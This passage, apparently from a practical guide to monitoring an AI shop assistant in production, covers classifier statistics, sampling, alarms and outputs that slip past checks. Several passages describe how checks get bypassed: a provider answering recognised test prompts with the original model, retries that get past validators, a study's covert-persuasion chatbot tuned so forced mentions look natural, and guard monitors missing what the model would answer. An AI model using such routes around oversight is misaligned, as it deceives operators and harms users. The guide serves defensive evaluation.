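Some faults affect only part of the traffic, as those at Anthropic in 2025 did (see the section on past failures), and test prompts can miss them. If a faulty server handles 2% of requests, there is a 74% chance that none of B3IT's 15 requests will reach it. About 16 of Stability Monitor's 800 requests would reach it, but 16 odd replies may not stand out from normal variation. Faults can also be limited to one region or type of account, so the shop should send test prompts from the same region and with the same kind of access as its real traffic.

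**Long sessions.** A one-letter probe cannot reveal a fault that appears only after 40 messages. The shop could store 20 long conversations and send them to the model once a day, each with a fixed final question. At 20,000 tokens each and $3 per million input tokens, this would cost about $1.20 a day.

A test that checks only the first token of a reply can miss changes later in the reply. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten replies at busy times without affecting the first token, though they consider such changes rare. Longer probes would catch them, as would tracking the word counts of live replies.

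A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the original model. An honest provider has little reason to do this, but a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model has one. A provider could also store its earlier answers and return them again, perhaps just to save money.

**The application.** Most of the methods above send their prompts straight to the endpoint. If someone at the shop deletes a line from the assistant's instructions, or the order database returns the wrong customer's order, the answer to "x" will stay the same. The shop therefore needs some probes that go through its whole application, like the teapot complaint. Comparing the two kinds of probe with live outputs helps to locate a fault:

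| Cause | Probes sent to the endpoint | Probes sent through the application | Live outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider replaces the model | Change | Change | Usually change |
| Shop edits the assistant's instructions | Same | Usually change | Usually change |
| Customers ask about more long orders | Same | Same | Change |
| Fault on 2% of servers | Usually look the same | Usually look the same | May change slightly |
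| Fault only in long sessions | Same | Same, unless a probe is long | May change slightly |

Probes also don't measure how the assistant answers questions outside the set. If the shop starts selling coffee machines and the assistant gives the wrong warranty period for them, every old probe will still get its usual answer. Staff can add new probes each month, but they should keep the old ones unchanged and compare each answer only with earlier answers to the same probe.

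## Setting alarms and estimating how many bad outputs are missed

Probe prompts and shift tests can show that the invented shop's assistant has changed, but not how many harmful replies reach customers. Suppose 10 of its 100,000 replies a day are seriously harmful, for example because they threaten a customer or insult their religion. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate checks every reply:

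| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 98,990 | 98,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Precision is 8 ÷ 1,008, or about 0.8%. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each flagged reply would read for more than eight hours and find about one harmful reply an hour. The validator for unanswered questions had a false alarm rate five times as high, yet its precision was 64%, because one reply in ten was bad. The general formula is:

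precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

When harm is rare, better recall hardly affects precision. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 7.4%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 44%.

Rates this low occur in real services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures count signs of distress, not harmful outputs, but estimating either involves the same statistical problem of measuring rare events. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

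Published precision figures tend to be relative. According to *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026), OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests but caught the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. The same improvement would cut the shop's flags from 1,008 to about 524, but precision would still be only 1.5%.

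### Correcting the flagged share

The classifier flags 1.008% of replies, about 100 times the true rate of harm. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests, tries to recover the true rate. It starts from the two sources of flags:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

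flagged share = false alarm rate + prevalence × (recall − false alarm rate)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the shop this is (1.0079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.01%, or 10 replies a day, which is correct. But the shop has to estimate the false alarm rate, and a small mistake ruins the result:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated harmful replies a day |
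|---|---|
| 0.9% | 136 |
| 1.0% (true) | 10 |
| 1.1% | −117 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate makes the estimate nearly 14 times too high, or negative, depending on its direction. To know the rate to within 0.1 points, staff would have to label about 38,000 acceptable replies, which would take more than 300 hours of reading. Even if they knew the rate exactly, chance variation in the daily number of false alarms would give the estimate a standard error of about 40 replies. A mistake about recall matters much less. If the shop assumed a recall of 70% instead of 80%, it would estimate 11 harmful replies.

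The correction works well when bad items are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it on a scanner that looks for security flaws in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of skills. It had 82.5% recall and a 5.8% false alarm rate, so the corrected estimate of the share with flaws was 26.5%. If the false alarm rate were 4.8% instead, the estimate would rise only to 27.4%.

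When an event is rare, the correction can be applied only to a group of cases where it is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of road crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which occurred in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, almost any false alarm rate would have made the corrected count meaningless, so the researchers corrected only within a group of reports likely to mention pregnancy, where the share that did was about a thousand times higher. The shop could do the same with replies that contain threatening words, but the result would not cover threats made without those words.

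The correction also fails if a check flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 simulated conversations, its automatic gate reported no failures, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects.

A classifier's error rates measured on an old model's outputs may not apply to a new model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's recall minus its false alarm rate, which is the denominator in the correction, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one set of error rates for different models could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. If the shop replaces the assistant's model,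 it has to measure its classifier's errors again.

### Reading replies that nobody flagged

Staff who read all 1,008 flagged replies still won't know whether the classifier missed two harmful ones or 200, so they have to read some unflagged replies too.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find none harmful. If the true share of harmful replies is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 ÷ n when a sample of n replies contains no harmful ones.

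For the 98,992 unflagged replies, the upper bound is about 99 harmful replies a day, although the true number is 2. The result is therefore compatible with any recall from about 7%, which is 8 ÷ (8 + 99), to 100%. The sample had only a 6% chance of containing either of the two harmful replies. To lower the bound to 10 a day, staff would have to read about 30,000 replies. They could read 3,000 a week for ten weeks, provided the rate of missed harmful replies stayed the same.

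Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to recall. Their gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so its recall on such defects could still be as high as 3 ÷ 23, or 13%.

### Choosing which replies to read

With random sampling, staff spend most of their reading time on replies about delivery dates. They can instead read more of the replies that score just below the threshold, as long as they correct for the different chances of selection. To do this, they count each harmful reply they find as 1 divided by its probability of selection.

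Suppose the shop reads 2,000 of the 4,992 highest-scoring unflagged replies and 1,000 of the other 94,000. Each harmful reply found in the high-scoring group then counts as 2.5 harmful replies in the estimate, and each one found in the rest counts as 94. If both missed replies are in the high-scoring group, staff will find 0.8 a day on average, compared with 0.06 under random sampling. But if they find none, the upper bound for the low-scoring group alone is 282 a day, almost three times the bound from the random sample. Weighted sampling is good at finding harmful replies that the classifier nearly flagged, but it provides weaker evidence about harm that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

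Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that items with low scores can still be selected. In three policy areas, using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample for the same labelling budget.

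Sampling that favors high-scoring outputs too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using it unchanged, although 20% of the sampled items were violations. The few low-scoring violations in the sample each represented so many others that they dominated the estimate.

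**Prediction-powered inference** combines a few human labels with many machine scores. It takes the flagged share for all replies and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample:

estimate = flagged share of all replies + (bad share of sample − flagged share of sample)

In the earlier sample of 1,000, people judged that 10% of replies left the question unanswered, and the validator flagged 12.5%. If the validator flags 13% of the whole day's replies, the estimated share that left the question unanswered is 13% + 10% − 12.5% = 10.5%. The standard error is 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the human labels alone.

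A tuned version multiplies the machine's part by a number, λ, and leaves the human labels as they are:

estimate = bad share of sample + λ × (flagged share of all replies − flagged share of sample)

The best λ here is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 10.3% with a standard error of 0.70 points. Without the validator, it would take about 1,860 human labels to get the same standard error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine scores are biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, even the untuned method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same labels.

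The method has also worked at Amazon. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to 30 human labels of search results and cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 more labels would have. In a production system, 100 labels were enough to pick the best of three versions, and a live experiment on sales confirmed the choice.

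It does little for rare harm, because nearly every flag is a false alarm. These are the standard errors for the shop if staff read about 4,000 replies a day and make no mistakes. The true number of harmful replies is 10:

| Method | Replies read | Standard error (replies a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4,008 of all replies | 15 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | Same sample | 155 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | Same sample | 15 |
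| All flagged, plus random unflagged | 1,008 + 3,000 | 8 |
| All flagged, plus weighted unflagged | 1,008 + 3,000 | 2 if the missed replies score high, 14 if they score low |

For serious harm, the shop should therefore read all the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest, ideally weighting that sample partly by score. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for common faults such as unanswered questions.

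### When reviewers disagree or miss things

These calculations treat human labels as correct, but even experts often disagree. OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had two people review the same 80 conversations. The reviewers agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.61, but one reported 15 defective conversations and the other nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

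People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images contained them, the students missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

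In the shop's unflagged sample, only about one reply in 50,000 is harmful. The size of the effect may differ for reading text, which is a different task from judging cells. But if staff miss half of the harmful replies, finding none in 3,000 gives an upper bound of about 200 a day instead of 99.

Practice examples can help reviewers miss fewer harmful replies. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied it among the images on which people received feedback. When half of these images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses. With 20% in the feedback images, the miss rate was 28% for yes-or-no votes and about 9% for the group's average probabilities after correction against known cases. The shop could mix harmful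 replies written by its staff into the review queue, tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and leave these replies out of the estimates.

Reviewers can also inflate the estimate by marking harmless replies as harmful. In a random sample of 3,000 unflagged replies, each harmful label adds 33 to the daily estimate, so a second person should check every harmful label before it is counted. Pinterest sends the items with the most influence on an unusual result to policy experts, who often find that the content is borderline rather than clearly harmless.

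### Reading private conversations

Customers may tell the assistant about an illness or give their home address, so the shop should limit who reads conversations and how long it keeps them. Pinterest's labelling system receives content and its metadata but no user identities, and stores samples in tables with restricted access and time limits. Its model does most of the labelling, so people see less disturbing material. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) say the company monitors use with "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes".

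Privacy measures can affect estimates of how many bad outputs are missed. If customers can opt out of human review, the sample represents only those who did not. Removing names and addresses can also hide harm, such as the assistant revealing one customer's address to another. A validator should check for such leaks before the shop removes these details.

### Log, review, block or roll back

The response to a flag should depend on how serious the harm would be and how likely the flag is to be right. The shop's rules might look like this:

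| Possible harm | Uncertain flag | Confident or confirmed flag |
|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | Log | Log, and read a sample each week |
| Insult to a customer's religion | Review the same day | Block, and pass the customer to staff |
| Advice to use a kettle with a damaged cord | Block until someone has checked | Block, and call the person on duty |
| Several harmful replies after a new release | Review at once | Roll back the release |

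At 0.8% precision, blocking every flagged reply would withhold about 125 acceptable replies for each harmful one. That makes sense only if showing a harmful reply is at least 125 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one. Dangerous advice may be that bad, but rudeness probably isn't.

A second check can make blocking more practical. Suppose a strong LLM judge reads the 1,008 flagged replies, with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate on them. It flags about seven harmful replies and 20 acceptable ones, so precision rises to about 26%. Staff can read these 27 replies in 15 minutes, and at the earlier price of 0.156 cents a call, the judge costs about $1.60 a day. Together, the two checks catch 72% of harmful replies instead of 80%. The shop has to measure the judge's error rates on flagged replies, because these are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

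Rolling back to an earlier version suits a fault that affects many replies. The shop can restore its old instructions in minutes if it has kept them, but it can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn.

### Alarm budgets and who acts

An alarm budget is the number of alarms that staff can properly investigate. The shop can set its classifier's threshold so that the number of flagged replies fits this budget, as in the section on toxicity. Alarms that wake someone at night need a much smaller budget, perhaps one false alarm every two years for each kind of harm.

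What the shop counts determines how useful such an alarm is. Suppose a bad release triples the number of harmful replies from 10 to 30 a day:

- The classifier's flags rise from 1,008 to 1,024, well within their normal daily variation of about 32.
- The judge's flags rise from 27 to about 42. An alarm at 45 would go off by chance about once in three years, but would catch this rise on only about a third of days.
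- Harmful replies confirmed by staff rise from about 7 to 22. An alarm at 17 would go off by chance about once in two years and would usually catch the rise on the first day.

The confirmed count is the best trigger, but it is available only after someone has read the replies. Even with that count, the shop could reliably detect only week-to-week rises of more than about 55% in confirmed cases. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. If a change exceeds the limit for its policy, the system pages an on-call owner. Labelling errors tend to raise the measured rate of a rare harm, so staff label the same items again before they accept a sudden rise as real.

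Other published counts are less useful for planning. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Nobody can calculate precision from that number without knowing how many conversations OpenAI flagged or reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

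Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate detection and notification, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. They stress clear responsibilities and escalation procedures. The shop should name one person on duty who may block a type of reply, pause refunds or restore the old instructions without asking a manager first. It should also name a deputy who gets the alarm if that person doesn't respond within, say, 15 minutes.

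The ordering agent shows what can happen when a check's findings don't trigger any action. Its LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. Zhang and colleagues found that the gate did not use the judge's scores or notes. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The shop can look for such gaps by sending a harmful test reply through the live system once a month and timing how long someone takes to act.

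## Harmful and wrong outputs that pass the checks

The ordering agent's judge noticed bugs that its gate ignored. Other bad outputs contain nothing for a check to notice, because the evidence against them is somewhere other than in the text it reads. At the invented shop, staff might find four kinds among the replies that passed:

| Why the check passes it | Invented example | What would reveal it |
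|---|---|---|
| The fact lies outside the text | "You can return the kettle within 30 days," when the limit is now 14 | The current returns policy |
| The harm depends on the customer | The assistant suggests almond biscuits to someone with a nut allergy | The customer's earlier messages |
| The pattern spans many outputs | The assistant recommends the shop's own-brand kettle more often than staff would | Many recommendations, and a standard to compare them with |
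| Something is missing | "Yes, you can return it," with no mention of the deadline | A list of what such a reply should contain |

### Facts outside the text

Voting rules are a good test for factual errors because officials publish the right answers. A US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned researchers to put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A toxicity classifier or a coherence judge would probably pass nearly all of these answers, because an answer that gives a registration deadline a week late can be as polite and coherent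 as one that gives the right date.

In a nonprofit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected because part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

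The States United Democracy Center, which works with state election officials, collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February 2026. Its report, *AI and Elections*, reports no factual errors in any of them, which seems to contradict these figures. But the questions covered only three states and were asked months before the election. At least 79 of Google's responses were bare lists of links, which leave little room for a false statement.

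A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess on difficult questions in subjects such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

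According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model's accuracy evidently doesn't determine how often it guesses instead of declining to answer.

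If customers asked the shop's assistant 100 warranty questions it didn't know the answer to, it would give 59 wrong answers at a rate of 59% and four at a rate of 4%. These rates may not apply to the shop, because its assistant can read the warranty documents and the test is deliberately hard. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores even though the models had not changed.

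### Harm that depends on the person

The reply "Our almond biscuits are a popular gift" is harmless to most customers but could be dangerous to one who mentioned a nut allergy ten messages earlier. A validator that checks only the latest reply cannot distinguish these two cases. The order in OrderBench that added cheese sauce for a customer who avoided dairy is a similar error.

An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation can still struggle to identify manipulation. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 LLM judges on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. A human annotator and the judges each assigned every conversation to one of eight kinds of harm or to "no harm". Manipulation was defined as covert influence on the user, including emotional blackmail, gaslighting and persuading someone to make in-app purchases. The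 highest precision any judge reached was 75% for manipulation, compared with 98% for sexual behaviour. Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness with hostile stereotypes that contain no slur.

Precision on the "no harm" label is more useful here than precision on manipulation, which doesn't show how many manipulative conversations the judges missed. It is the share of passed conversations that were harmless, and it was below 80% for 16 of the 20 judges. More than one in five of the conversations that each of those judges passed contained harm.

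False alarms do not lower that figure, although Ren and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of too many of them. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations, yet every conversation it passed was harmless.

About 78% of the conversations in the benchmark were harmful. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer, a conversation that the same judges passed would be much more likely to be harmless. But the benchmark includes only conversations that at least four of six smaller models had flagged, so it leaves out harm that most of those models missed. Such harm could be harder to detect than these results suggest. The annotator also revised the labels after seeing the judges' answers, which probably raised the judges' scores.

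### Patterns across many outputs

Suppose customers ask the shop's assistant 2,000 times a day which kettle to buy, and it names the shop's own brand in 45% of its answers. Each recommendation is defensible by itself. A shift test would detect a recent rise from 30%, but it would miss a share that has been 45% since launch, because the shop has no earlier period with a lower share to compare it with.

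The shop could have its staff answer 400 of the questions the assistant answered. If the staff choose the shop's own brand 120 times and the assistant chooses it 180 times, a two-proportion test gives a z of about 4.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The harm from such a slant depends on how far it changes what people think or do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured this with a chatbot they built themselves. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight:

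- One group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic arose naturally.
- A control group used the chatbot without these instructions.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion changed about 1% of answers (interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points) and the open conversation changed 21%.

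Lack of opportunity seems to explain much of the difference. Basic income never came up for 40% of the covert group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. In a separate test, people had to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, which moved their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. A shop's AI assistant has far more opportunities to slant its answers than a general chatbot with a political message, because customers regularly ask it about products. The small political effect therefore doesn't show that slanted product advice would be harmless to customers.

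The experiment did not test output monitoring, but it illustrates how hard such a pattern can be to find. By a rough calculation, basic income came up in only a few percent of the covert group's sessions. Velez and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify each mention as natural or forced and removed closing paragraphs that it classified as forced, so the remaining mentions were less likely to strike a reviewer as odd. An operator who already suspected the topic could simply count the replies that mention it.

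### Omissions

States United's study found no factual errors, but when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list in 88.9% of its answers. Joanna Lydgate, the organisation's president, describes these answers in *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) as "Not wrong, but missing people who had filed". Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing.

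ChatGPT also often failed to say where a voter could find the full answer. It mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers about polling places, but in only 34% of its other answers. States United's explanation is that a chatbot cannot find a voter's polling place without an address, so it has to send them to the official site, but it can attempt the other questions itself.

A coherence judge can detect that a reply ignored part of the customer's question. But "Yes, you can return the kettle" answers "Can I return it?", and nothing in the question indicates that the reply should also give a deadline. The shop can catch this omission by requiring any reply that approves a return to contain "14 days" and checking for the phrase with a text search. This works for a few important facts, but with 20 required statements, every reply would read like the terms and conditions, and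 customers would probably stop reading the replies.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same outputs as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 200 of 1,000 wrong outputs. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 40. If 150 of the 200 are the same outputs, adding the second checker reduces the misses only from 200 to 150.

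The model that writes the answers and the model that checks them can fail on the same cases because they were trained on similar text or were given the same document. If the assistant and the judge both receive a returns page that still lists the old 30-day return period, the judge will confirm the wrong answer. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that guard models that screen users' requests catch a larger share of the requests the model would refuse anyway than of those it would answer.

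The shop can measure the overlap by running both judges on its seeded errors and counting the ones both miss. If the overlap is large, a different source of information will probably help more than a different model. For instance, the result of checking a reply against the order database doesn't depend on how plausible the reply sounds.

### Retrying until a check passes

Retries hide the outputs that a validator cannot recognise as wrong. Suppose 10% of the assistant's outputs are wrong, and a validator catches 80% of these without raising any false alarms. Out of 1,000 first attempts:

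1. The 900 correct outputs pass.
2. The validator rejects 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and passes the other 20.
3. The application retries the 80. If the retries have the same error rate, 72 are correct and eight are wrong, and one or two of the eight pass.
4. This continues until every output has passed.

Of the delivered outputs, 2.2% are wrong (2% ÷ (90% + 2%)). The validator has already passed all the delivered outputs, so running it on them again would find no errors.

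This calculation assumes that each retry is a fresh chance to get the answer right. Errors often come from particular questions instead. Suppose the assistant always gets 10% of questions wrong, but words its answer differently each time, so the validator has a new 20% chance of missing the error. The more attempts the shop allows, the more of these answers get through:

| Attempts allowed | Wrong share if errors are random | Wrong share if the same questions always fail |
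|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 9.0% |

With ten attempts, the validator barely changes the error rate for these questions, and the shop pays for many extra calls. The shop would do better to allow one retry and then pass the conversation to staff.

The original error rate can still be calculated from the log of first attempts, but not from the final results. The validator rejected 8% of first attempts, and dividing this by its recall of 80% gives an error rate of 10%.

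Developers can cause the same problem without automatic retries. If they keep editing the assistant's instructions until the validator flags fewer replies, some edits will improve the replies and others will only make the errors harder for the validator to detect. Staff can tell which kind an edit is by grading a random sample of replies before and after it, without seeing the validator's results.

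### Comparing answers with sources

Searching the returns policy for "30 days" is enough to check a number, but checking other claims takes a model. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a small model, with 770 million parameters, to decide whether a document supports a claim. Its accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was about 75%, close to GPT-4's, at around one four-hundredth of the cost. Newer models should do better, but even GPT-5.4 agreed only modestly with people about whether the university policy assistant's claims were supported.

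The source itself may also be wrong. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from websites the chatbots cited, and many of these sites appeared to contain AI-written material. A validator that compared each guide with its cited sources would have missed these errors.

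OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but this did not prevent significant errors. Providing a good source is evidently not enough if the model can still use a worse one. The shop's validator should therefore read the returns period from the policy that staff maintain, not from whichever page the assistant retrieved.

### Asking the same question several times

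If no source is available, disagreement between repeated answers can reveal a guess. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the meanings of the answers instead of their wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to an entailment model. "You have two weeks" and "The limit is 14 days" belong together.
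3. Calculate the entropy from the share of answers in each group, p:

semantic entropy = −sum of p × ln p

Suppose the shop's assistant is asked ten times how long a kettle's warranty lasts. Five answers give two years, three give one year and two give three years. The entropy is 1.03, and a validator with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer. If all ten answers give two years, the entropy is zero.

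Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers, reached 0.69. The models tested are now old, so the figures may differ for current ones.

The method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the assistant's instructions still give the old returns period, the assistant will answer "30 days" all ten times, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about models that have learned a false fact from their training data.

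Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much computation as answering once. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduces this by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activations during a single answer. The shop could use this method only if it ran an open model on its own hardware.

### Customers' corrections and later outcomes

Customers know things that a validator can't tell from the reply, such as whether a refund reached their account, and they often mention them in the conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the chats they annotated. A message like "No, I asked about the blue one" shows that a reply was wrong, even though it may have passed every check.

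The shop can also discover the wrong deadline from later records, including repeat complaints, reversed refunds and returns that its warehouse refused, but not quickly. Suppose 300 customers a day read that they have 30 days to return a kettle, and 5% of them send it back after the actual 14-day limit. The warehouse will eventually refuse about 15 parcels a day, but the first refusals come two weeks after the error began. By then, 4,200 customers have received the wrong information.

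Outcomes also depend on things other than the assistant's answers. A customer may write again because the courier lost the parcel, so staff need to read some of the conversations before they blame the assistant. They also cannot work out the overall error rate from complaints, because many customers never complain.

Some harms produce no complaint because the user doesn't notice them. A voter with an incomplete list of candidates cannot tell who is missing, and a customer who bought the own-brand kettle may be happy with it. Potentially harmful conversations can even get higher ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations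 where the potential was greater. User approval also contributed to the 2025 sycophancy episode, described in the next section.

### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

The study of 1.5 million conversations relied on automated analysis that protects users' privacy. Anthropic had described an earlier system of this kind in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It works in four steps:

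1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small.
4. Analysts look through the groups instead of the conversations.

On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules. It also identified harmful translation requests that Anthropic's usual classifiers had missed.

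The shop could use the same method to examine its kettle recommendations, but the summarising model would have to record which product the assistant recommended and why. A general summary such as "customer wanted advice on kettles" leaves out the slant. If the summarising model has the same blind spots as the assistant, it may omit the slant even when asked for these details.

Discarding small groups protects customers, but it also hides rare harms. If a group needs at least 50 conversations, the shop's ten seriously harmful replies a day will not form their own group. They may end up in a larger group with a harmless title, so the system cannot replace the classifier and the review queue.

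### Why cheap checks are still worth running

If the errors are random, the validator in the retry example reduces the wrong outputs among 100,000 deliveries from 10,000 to about 2,200. It is worth keeping even though it cannot find the rest, but a pass rate of 100% does not mean an error rate of zero.

Cheap checks also make the slower methods affordable. Sampling ten answers to every question would multiply the shop's model costs, but a text search can select the 6,000 replies a day that mention a warranty period, so the shop can use semantic entropy on those alone. Staff also have more time for subtle errors if the checks catch truncated replies and refunds on nonexistent orders.

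Once staff understand an error, they can often write a simple check for it. For example, after the warehouse refuses the first late parcels, a search for "30 days" in replies about returns would catch the same mistake within a second.

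## What past failures in production show

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published postmortems, or accounts of what went wrong, after bad outputs reached their users. These give causes and dates that outsiders could hardly have worked out. But each company has a reputation to protect, so it helps to compare its account with what reporters and users found.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers, 2025

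In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three separate faults:

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
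|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) |
| Likeliest token dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus) |

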